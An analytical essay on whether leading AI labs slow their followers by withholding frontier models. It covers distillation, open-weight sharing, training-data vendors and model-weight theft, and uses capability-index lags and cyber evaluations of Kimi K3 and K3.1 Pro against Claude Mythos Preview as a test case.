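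Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on the AIME maths competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly stopped to recheck an earlier step, often with the word "wait".

For R1 itself, DeepSeek added thousands of cold-start examples and several further stages of training. R1 did only slightly better than R1-Zero on AIME (79.8 percent) and worse on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (71.5 against 75.8 percent). The extra training mostly made the model easier to use. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. It scored 24.7 on AlpacaEval, which tests how well models reply to ordinary requests, while R1 scored 87.6. So even if DeepSeek took its cold-start examples from a competitor's model, they would explain R1's readable prose better than its maths ability.

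OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of harvesting its outputs, and in September 2026 it made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). R1-Zero doesn't disprove the accusation against DeepSeek. Guo and colleagues say that they pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data. But they acknowledge that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study, also describes the reasoning data used in R1-Zero's reinforcement learning as coming from unknown sources.

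DeepSeek ran a second experiment to rule out that the starting model had already learned from o1. It applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on the 2024 AIME, against 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. On the 2025 AIME, which took place after Alibaba released the starting model, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6 percent. This is good evidence that the method works without o1's outputs, though it can't exclude some help from older OpenAI models, whose answers were already common on the web. The 22 percent score is also far below the 78 percent from the first experiment.

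Training without a stronger model's outputs also takes a lot of compute. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47 percent on AIME after DeepSeek gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same base model reached 72.6 percent when DeepSeek trained it on R1's outputs instead. In early attempts with even smaller models, reinforcement learning produced no meaningful improvement. Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning requires a capable base model, hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. Losing access to a leader's reasoning traces will therefore hurt followers with little compute the most.

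### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

Customers could put questions to o1, but nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, when a small academic team set out to match it. DeepMind had demonstrated the system at CASP14, a 2020 prediction competition. The academics knew that AlphaFold 2 took in the aligned sequences of related proteins, processed them with attention (the transformer's central mechanism) and predicted the structure directly, using a final module that treated rotations in space consistently. They didn't know the detailed architecture, the quantities that DeepMind had trained the system to minimise, or its new training techniques.

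The team had a working system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. Epoch AI notes that the RoseTTAFold paper and DeepMind's full description of AlphaFold 2 appeared on the same day, 15 July 2021, so the academics can't have relied on the description. On the CASP14 proteins, RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 percent on a measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, compared with 90 percent for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half as much computation to train.

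RoseTTAFold is better evidence than R1 that followers can largely reproduce a model without access to it. But AlphaFold 2 was unusually easy to try to copy. The experimentally determined protein structures used to train such systems were public, and academics trained RoseTTAFold on 64 graphics processors in four weeks. A follower trying to rebuild a frontier language model would need its own data and thousands of chips, and could make far fewer failed attempts.

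### What a follower could learn about a secret model

In both cases the leader had announced the result and let outsiders see that the system worked. OpenAI's customers could test o1, and the organisers of CASP14 scored AlphaFold 2's predictions against unpublished structures. The academics also had an outline of the design. So neither case shows what happens when a leader keeps its result secret.

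A company can withhold a model without keeping it secret. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI announced that it had a model with gold-medal-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) expected the model to stay unreleased for months. Competitors couldn't query it, but they knew the result was possible. Such an announcement gives followers much of what the early news about AlphaFold 2 gave the academics, though it reveals less about the method.

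A follower that doesn't know a model exists has to rely on indirect evidence. It might notice that a competitor's public models are improving unusually fast, that the competitor is buying a new kind of data, or that the competitor's researchers have stopped publishing on some subject. Any of these would suggest that something has worked, but not what. The clues before o1 were roughly like this, and they were enough for other labs to work on the right subject, but OpenAI still succeeded first.

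In the example with five research directions, secrecy would delay the follower by the four months that an announcement saves. If the follower had five times the compute, it could test every direction at once and find the right one in two months anyway. Secrecy therefore does the most harm to followers that have too little compute to explore widely, and Chinese labs have much less compute than the leading American ones.

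Cloutier and colleagues are sceptical that any advantage of this kind can last. "Nothing stays secret forever," they write, and they find that open models have caught up faster in each successive period. But in their account, other labs identify and reverse-engineer an advance after the leader has deployed its new model to users at scale. Their evidence doesn't cover an advance that nobody outside the company has seen in use.

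### Papers and people

Published papers can give followers a complete method. Companies decide whether to publish research separately from whether to release a model, so papers could keep appearing even if the best models were withheld. System cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, would probably become rarer if companies released fewer models. They reveal more about what a model can do than about how to build it, so followers would mainly lose evidence of what is possible.

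Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need to train a model with it, which might take three months while the leader kept improving. Usually the follower must also work out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy what worked elsewhere. Economists have found that companies benefit from each other's research. In one estimate, a company's market value rises by two to three percent when others working on similar technology increase their research spending by ten percent. Epoch AI doubts, though, that effects of this size could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, especially since leaders can learn from followers' papers too.

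Researchers who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Withholding a model doesn't stop them from leaving, and someone who has worked on a secret model at least knows that it exists. A company can limit what departing researchers know by telling fewer employees about the model, but then fewer can help improve it.

Few researchers seem to take this knowledge to China. Most Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay, according to Epoch AI, and pay is probably part of the reason. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while their counterparts at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. Knowledge probably moves more easily between American companies, several of which are in the San Francisco Bay Area. Epoch AI has heard only by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after the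 announcement, but finds it plausible.

Chinese followers can benefit indirectly if one American company withholds a breakthrough and a second works it out. Once the second company puts it in a product, followers can query that product instead. A company that withholds alone therefore delays distillation only until a competitor releases something equivalent.

### Open-weight models and shared methods

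When a follower releases a model with open weights, other followers can benefit from its work by downloading the model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes how this works in China, based on private conversations in early 2026. DeepSeek supplies a base model that is close to the frontier, and other labs concentrate on post-training. One person at a frontier lab claimed that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was built on the foundations of DeepSeek V3, and Zhipu's GLM-5 on those of V3.2. Another said people in their own organisation believed that months of experiments could still produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

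AI Proem could not verify these claims and warns that they leave out a lot of original work. Moonshot built K2.5 by training its own K2 base model on about 15 trillion more tokens. That is slightly more than the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, so Moonshot did substantial training of its own. One of the newsletter's readers asked why Kimi and GLM models outscore DeepSeek's if their makers depend so heavily on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's designs and published methods may have been more useful to these labs than its weights.

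If American companies withheld their models, followers could still learn from each other's open-weight models and papers. One follower would have to make each discovery first, but if DeepSeek worked out what a withheld American model was doing and published the method, every other follower could start using it that day. The R1 paper also lists approaches that failed, which saves other labs from repeating them.

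Chinese developers could themselves stop releasing open models. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, though it releases most of the others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party say in a joint report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Baidu, by contrast, had been committed to closed models but opened one after R1, citing DeepSeek as a reason.

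*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. A restriction on overseas access to these models would mainly affect foreigners, including those developers. Chinese labs could still share with each other under licence, though with more friction than a public download.

If Chinese labs stopped sharing altogether, each would have to pay for its own base model and repeat experiments that others had already done. The weaker labs would lose more than the strongest, which contributes more than it takes. The usual measure of China's lag depends on the country's best model, so it would mainly reflect the strongest lab's smaller loss. Over time, though, even that lab would miss the others' discoveries.

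If American labs withheld their best models, that might encourage Chinese labs to close theirs. Giving a model away is a good way to win users when better closed models are on sale. A Chinese lab with the best model on the market would have more reason to charge for it.

### Companies that sell training tasks

Labs can buy the hard questions and reliable checkers that reinforcement learning needs. Several American companies that supply the leading American labs, including Mercor and Surge AI, also sell to Chinese labs. According to an account AI Proem heard, an American lab pays about $10 million for a premium dataset with one or two months of exclusive access, and Chinese labs then buy part of it for $1 million to $2 million. If this is common, some of the lag between the two countries is the time until exclusivity ends plus the time it takes to train on the data.

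The scale of the trade is uncertain. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the business magazine Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year on all kinds of data labelling. Forbes got the figure from two entrepreneurs, who said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk also reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

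Some evidence suggests that such purchases help. Mercor reported that training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks raised its first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks from 16 to 27 percent. Mercor has an interest in the result, but the gain is large for so few tasks. EconoTimes reports that SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published *RL Environments and RL for Science*, believes Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.AI, and that these played a major part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

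Withholding a model doesn't affect this trade in training data, but leading labs can restrict it in other ways. After Meta's 2025 deal with Scale AI, then one of the largest data vendors, several labs mostly stopped buying from Scale. SemiAnalysis explains that they didn't want Meta to see which data they requested most, since a lab's orders reveal what it is working on. Labs could also demand longer exclusive rights to the data they buy. And if a lab's internal model can write good training tasks, the lab may not need to buy them from a vendor, leaving the vendor nothing to resell.

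*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that American policymakers have focused on chips and ignored data, though they could stop the training data sales under existing law. Meanwhile, *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* (Osawa) reports that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese model developers as customers.

A ban would have less effect now than it would have had a year or two ago. Kevin Xu found no full-fledged Chinese industry supplying expert data, but investors have since been trying to create one. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Huxiu, describes UniPat, which was less than a year old and reportedly raising about $300 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba as the rumoured lead investor. Chinese vendors now sell tasks, environments and checkers, and Huxiu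 puts them half a year to a year behind their American counterparts. Some suppliers still sell poor data, and model developers have begun to blacklist them.

### Stealing the model

Of these channels, only theft can give a follower the withheld model itself. Delaney and Acharya point out that a thief who waits for a public release is still a fast follower, because the leader has already been using the model for months. To reach the frontier, the thief has to steal the model while it is still internal.

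It is not clear that companies could prevent this. In 2024 the research organisation RAND defined five levels of security for AI developers. The first should stop amateur hackers, and the fifth should withstand the world's most capable attackers, with measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. Google said that Gemini 2.5, released in 2025, was in line with the second level. Other developers have already had security lapses. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained details of how its researchers design models. In 2025 an American government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Delaney and Acharya do not report that anyone took the weights in either case.

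Withholding a model makes its weights more attractive to steal. Followers who can buy the model's answers through fake accounts have less reason to steal the weights, which are more useful but much harder and riskier to get. Once the answers are no longer for sale, theft may be the only way to get the model's abilities without rebuilding them. Delaney and Acharya add that a model becomes far more valuable to a thief when it can do AI research, which is also when its owner has the most reason to keep it internal.

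A withheld model should be easier to guard, because it can stay in a few data centres, while a model with millions of customers has to run in many. But to use the model for research, the company still has to give its researchers and automated systems access to it. Isolating it further would slow that research and might put off potential hires. Strong security also takes time to put in place, as Delaney and Acharya warn, whereas the incentive to steal the model increases as soon as access ends. A company that withheld its best model before improving its security could therefore make a successful theft more likely.

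How much a follower would gain from theft depends on what it steals. Code and research notes explain how to build a model, but the follower still needs the data and chips to train it. Stolen weights work immediately on suitable hardware. The follower could also distil the stolen model by training its own model on the full output probabilities, which customers never see. It would still need many chips to run the stolen model at its owner's scale. The leader would also train a better model, so to keep up the follower would have to steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

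## How far behind followers are, and the test of Claude Mythos Preview

It is hard to work out how many months any one of these channels saves a follower. Their combined effect shows up in the lag between a leader's model and the follower's model that matches it. That lag is easier to measure, but analysts disagree about it too. One analyst's estimates for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, ranged from five weeks to six months, depending on the benchmarks and the method.

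Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview allows a more direct test of how much releases help followers catch up. Anthropic's staff had access to it by 24 February 2026 and selected partners got it on 7 April, but the company never made it generally available, so any follower that caught up with it did so without ordinary access.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A benchmark can distinguish between models only within a limited range of ability. If the best models all score close to 100 percent, or all close to zero, nobody can tell from the scores which is best. Comparing models from different years therefore requires combining many benchmarks. The ECI does this with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare candidates who took different exams.

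The method gives every model a single number for its capability, C. It gives every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, and predicts the model's score as

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.2, a model at 155 should score 73 percent and a model at 160 should score 88 percent. With a slope of 0.5, the model at 155 would score 92 percent. Steep benchmarks separate similar models well, but Epoch AI points out that they are likely to saturate quickly.

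Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that come closest to reproducing models' real scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, because two models with no tests in common can be compared through a third that shares some tests with each. Good results on hard benchmarks count for more, so a model can lead on several easier ones and still get a middling ECI. According to Epoch AI, highly specialised models may also score low despite being very capable in their own field.

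The scale has no maximum. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, one point represents roughly 26 days of progress.

Scores change as Epoch AI adds results. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 in one set of scores to 146.5 in a later one. That revision equals about seven weeks of progress at the frontier's pace, which is a good reason not to take lags quoted to a decimal place too seriously.

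### Kimi K3's lag on the ECI

According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic reported Mythos Preview's capability on its own version of the index, which combines internal and external benchmarks. scaling01 converted that figure to about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, with a 90 percent interval of 158 to 166. For K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary 155.5, with an interval of 153.9 to 158.2, from results that Epoch AI and Moonshot had published within days of the announcement.

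The table lists these alongside scaling01's figure for Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic's public model from June) and the scores Epoch AI published in May for earlier models.

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 (partners only) | 161 |
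| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 160 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026 | 155.5 |

The backward-looking lag is the time between the leaders first reaching K3's capability and K3's release. Capability rises in jumps from one model to the next, so a leading model rarely matches K3's score exactly. Measuring from the last leading model below K3 overestimates the lag, and measuring from the first one above it underestimates the lag. scaling01 put K3 just above GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out 5.3 months before K3, and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 4.4 months before. K3 was much closer to GPT-5.3 Codex, so the best single estimate is about 5.3 months.

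In Epoch AI's May scores, GPT-5.3 Codex is slightly above K3 instead. This doesn't change the answer, because the next model down, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on the same day. The uncertainty in K3's score matters more. If K3's true score were at the bottom of its interval, the leaders would have passed it with GPT-5.2 Pro, about seven months before K3's release. If it were at the top, they would have passed it with GPT-5.5, less than three months before.

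The other method is to fit a line through each country's best models over time and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this because it depends less on when models happen to be released and shows whether the gap is growing. It gives a gap of 6.1 months for K3. A fitted line can hide a sudden leap, though, so it might overstate the gap for a follower that has just made one. K3 doesn't seem to have done so, since its preliminary score is exactly on the existing Chinese trend, as thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3*.

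The forward-looking lag has to be forecast. K3 was about 5.5 points short of Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year. At that rate, Moonshot would match Mythos Preview a little under five months after K3, in early December 2026, eight months after Anthropic's announcement. scaling01's own forecast is 23 December, a lag of 8.6 months. It is slightly later because it uses Moonshot's fitted line, and K3 was slightly ahead of that line. The equivalent forecast for Z.ai is 8.8 months. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months, with an interval of nearly nine to more than 14.

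All of these estimates start from 7 April. Starting from 24 February adds six weeks and raises Moonshot's central estimate to about ten months, although scaling01 cautions that the version Anthropic's employees had in February may not have been finished.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models also show a difference between how far followers trail the leaders and how long they would need to reach the leaders' current level. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Edwards and Emberson found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months in an earlier analysis. But the average gap in capability was eight points, which a developer improving at 14 points a year would take almost seven months to close. The leaders had opened that gap in four months because they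 were improving unusually fast.

### Why other benchmarks give other lags

On the Intelligence Index, a popular ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. It scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, and Fable 5, released in June. scaling01's fitted trend for that index puts the lag at 2.9 months and projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027, but on the ECI the trend lines never cross.

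The two indexes measure different things. Tasks for AI agents and fairly short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and its weights don't depend on how hard each test is. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. That is worth measuring, particularly for customers, but developers can also improve quickly at such tasks with reinforcement learning. From K3's Artificial Analysis score, scaling01 predicted an ECI of 158.3, almost three points higher than the figure calculated from individual benchmarks. The higher figure would cut the lag from over five months to under three.

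K3's standing against rival models depends heavily on which tests are used. It led a ranking for designing web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for graphics processors, which is useful in AI research. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking, long documents or serious mathematics. Even so, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* says that the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

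Reports that the United States and China are nearly level often give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart. Such a figure doesn't convert into months, because a small difference in score could take weeks or a year to close, depending on the test and how near both models are to its maximum score.

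Cloutier and colleagues measure catch-up times only after an open model has matched a closed one, so they don't need to forecast. They choose benchmarks suited to each period and measure the time from when a closed model starts the period to when an open model reaches the same composite score. Kimi K2.6 took 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. The catch-up time has roughly halved in each period, though three periods are weak evidence for a general rule. By the same composite, K3 had already overtaken Fable 5, yet Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products and partly to the ease of training for public benchmarks, which developers can do by building practice environments that closely resemble the test.

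After K3 came out, Interconnects estimated that the lag had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine. This roughly agrees with the ECI bracket and seems a fair summary of how far behind followers were in July, if it refers only to public models and general ability.

### Whether a follower has matched Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was best known for its hacking ability, and hacking is also the ability with the best independent evidence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on it since 2023. AISI uses narrow tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a flaw in a program, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

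GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model tested, did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges it did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. One range is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, so it had shrunk. However, AISI warned that the result was not a basis for predicting whether open models would repeat the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

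K3 didn't. Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, according to The Decoder. Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models, which the institutes didn't name, averaged 76.2 percent. Three months after Mythos Preview was announced, the strongest Chinese model was far behind the frontier in this skill.

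Moonshot AI released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, used for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier as of June.

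AISI used three new ranges with stronger defences (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). On the first range, a small company network with up-to-date antivirus software, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the model started outside the network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. Neither broke into the third network, which had no known weaknesses, though OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models did so in every completed run.

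There were too few attempts to tell which of the two is better, but an open-weight model did reach roughly the level of Mythos 5 about four and a half months later. AISI didn't compare K3.1 Pro with Mythos Preview directly, but Mythos 5 is presumably at least as good at network attacks as the earlier preview. If so, a follower had matched Mythos Preview in network attacks by 23 October, six and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and eight months after its employees got access to it.

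AISI's December test didn't cover writing exploits, which is a separate skill. Moonshot's own figures suggest a large improvement over K3. The company removed security-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data, and the model still succeeded on 81 percent of tasks within three attempts in an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent, as Maier reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Moonshot says it doesn't want its open models to advance the frontier in hacking, and that closed models released three or more months earlier are still better at it than K3.1 Pro. Nobody outside the company can check this from an internal benchmark. But the 90.5 percent result does mean that Moonshot had a stronger hacking model in October than the one AISI tested.

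Whether K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview overall is less clear. If Moonshot kept to its earlier pace on the ECI, K3.1 Pro would score about 159, two points below Mythos Preview but within the margin of error. Its measured score could differ, especially because the model had much more reinforcement learning than K3, and that helps more on some benchmarks than others.

Other tests give conflicting results. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro a score of 55 on its index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Fable 5.1 is the successor to a model that scores about the same as Mythos Preview on the ECI, so K3.1 Pro appears to match Mythos Preview. But the index had already overstated K3's performance by almost three ECI points. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached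 a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave K3.1 Pro only 46 to 47 on the same index, 11 or 12 points behind the leaders, without explaining the drop. A revised index or a different setting could account for it.

A programming test from Surge AI suggests a larger gap. Its 60 tasks call for the judgement of a very senior engineer, such as choosing a design or noticing a hidden risk. K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 percent, about half the scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 50.6 percent. Surge AI has a commercial interest because it sells training data to leading labs, but it reportedly sells to Moonshot too. On balance, a follower had probably come close to Mythos Preview in general ability by late October, and may have matched it on the kinds of task that developers train for most.

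### Why this is a poor test of withholding

Followers usually take about six to eight months to catch up with models they can query. A similar lag for Mythos Preview would not show that withholding it made no difference, because followers soon had access to something almost as good.

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. The Pro version scored 159.4 on the ECI, less than two points below Mythos Preview, and AISI attributed April's jump in hacking ability to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Fable 5 came out in June and scored about 160. scaling01 thinks it is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview with extra safety training. If so, anyone who distilled Fable 5 was learning indirectly from Mythos Preview. K3 came out five weeks after Fable 5, which left Moonshot little time to use it, though American officials allege that the company did.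 K3.1 Pro came out four and a half months after Fable 5, leaving more time.

So for 58 days, from 24 February to 23 April, followers could not get access to Mythos Preview or buy anything comparable, and for most of that time they had no official confirmation that it existed. From 7 April they knew what the model could do, and some outsiders were using it. A leader that kept a model secret, and had no competitor about to release a comparable one, would be withholding much more.

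A follower that trains for the benchmarks analysts will use to compare it can appear to have caught up when it hasn't, which distorts the test in a similar direction. AISI's new ranges are less vulnerable to this than public benchmarks, but they cover only one kind of ability.

However, Moonshot might have trailed Mythos Preview by eight months even with unlimited access to it, because it lacked the compute for the experiments or for a model of that size. Mythos is rumoured to have ten trillion parameters, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. Moonshot's researchers were shocked when Nathan Lambert of Interconnects joked to them that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand top-end chips to work with. Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, which leaves a larger share of their compute for training, but they have much less compute in total.

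There is some evidence that K3's progress was largely Moonshot's own. Moonshot says that changes to the model's architecture and better training methods and data made K3 about two and a half times as efficient to scale as K2. One of the main changes develops an idea that academics published in 2024. Access to a competitor's answers doesn't supply improvements like that. Interconnects concludes that distillation from closed American models made at most a relatively small contribution, though this is the informed judgement of someone who has visited the lab, not a measurement. thezvi, who has no doubt that Moonshot distilled Claude, also thinks that distillation falls far short of explaining all of K3's progress.

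The measurements are too coarse to show whether losing access to Mythos Preview slowed Moonshot. At Moonshot's usual pace, a one-month delay would have lowered K3's score by about 1.2 points. The uncertainty interval around that score is more than four points wide, so the drop would be too small to detect. Even a two-month delay could go undetected.

A large effect would be easier to detect. If followers depended heavily on access to the very best model, they should have begun to fall behind their earlier trend after February. K3 did not fall behind, and AISI found in December that the lag in hacking had stayed broadly the same. This is decent evidence that one company can withhold one model for a few months without much effect on followers, at least while its competitors keep selling models nearly as good. It is very little evidence about what would happen if every leader stopped releasing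 its best models for a year or more. It also doesn't show that releases in general are unimportant, since followers had plenty of released models to learn from throughout.

The next few Chinese releases won't clearly show whether withholding models slows followers either. EconoTimes reported in November that American limits on advanced computing might delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 into 2027 and stretch the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 or more. If those models are late and the lag grows, the limits on chips will be an obvious explanation.

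### Why the lag behind internal models is longer

All the lags based on release dates leave out the time that a finished model spends inside the company. The correction is simple if both sides' delays are known:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos was finished in mid-February, 114 days before Fable 5 made similar ability public. If the leader had waited those 114 days to release its model and Moonshot only two weeks, K3's lag of 5.3 months would become about eight and a half months between finished models. scaling01 more cautiously suggests that American labs' more thorough safety testing might add a month to the lag.

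Cloutier and colleagues point out that long release delays are not new, and that the delay for Mythos was much shorter than the one for GPT-4. Slower releases by the leaders therefore don't explain why the measured catch-up time has been falling since 2023. But release delays still make each measured lag shorter than the real one.

A model that never reaches the public causes a bigger problem. The backward-looking lag depends only on when the leaders passed the follower's current level, so a much stronger model doesn't affect it. K3's lag would have been 5.3 months whether or not Mythos Preview existed. But the model does change the leader's estimated rate of improvement, which for Anthropic is 18 points a year on scaling01's trend without Mythos Preview and 25 with it. An outsider who didn't know about the model would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was improving, and so how long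 a follower would need to reach Anthropic's actual level.

Withholding models can make a follower appear to catch up. scaling01 suspects this happened in July, when Anthropic and OpenAI had presumably finished training Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but hadn't released them, so K3 was competing with their older models.

If a leader is five points ahead and releases nothing for a year while both sides improve by 14 points, the follower passes the leader's last public model after about four months. By the end of the year, the follower is nine points ahead of that model on every public ranking, but still five points behind the leader's best unreleased model.

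## How much leading companies hold back, and why

A year without releases is still hypothetical. In 2026 the leading American companies released some models late, limited others to chosen partners, and sold one with certain uses blocked. How much these measures hurt followers depends on which channels they close, and most leave several open.

### Ways of withholding a model

The mildest way to hold back a model is to delay its release. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI held for six months of safety research and testing. Followers can't distil a model or do research with it until it is released. If a leader began releasing every model three months later than it used to, followers would get each one three months later, which would add at most three months to the lag.

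A company can also limit a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive cybersecurity. Distillers can't get access by opening thousands of fake accounts when the seller vets every customer. They would have to reach the model through a partner, which gets easier as the programme grows. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had extended access to about 150 more organisations by the summer.

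A company could also keep its best model and sell a smaller one distilled from it. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected this, because the large model would be uneconomical to serve and outsiders might distil it. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is such a model. Its price, which *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* puts at around half that of Mythos Preview, is consistent with this, though Anthropic may have cut its costs in other ways.

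Hiding a model's reasoning text makes each answer less useful for training, but followers can still buy access to the model. Blocking certain requests still lets them use the model for everything else. Only full secrecy also keeps them from learning that a result is possible.

| Measure | Distillation | Use in a follower's research | News that the result is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Closed until release | Closed until release | Open if the company announces the model |
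| Partners only | Nearly closed | Nearly closed | Open if the company announces the model |
| Smaller distilled model on sale | Open at second hand | Open with a weaker model | Partly open |
| Hidden reasoning | Harder | Open | Open |
| Blocks on AI-research requests | Mostly open | Partly closed | Open |
| Full secrecy | Closed | Closed | Closed unless it leaks |

None of these measures prevents theft or stops researchers from taking what they know to another employer, and followers can still learn from each other's open-weight models.

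### Blocking frontier AI research

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with a filter for requests related to distillation. Fable 5 routes these requests, and some about hacking, biology and chemistry, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

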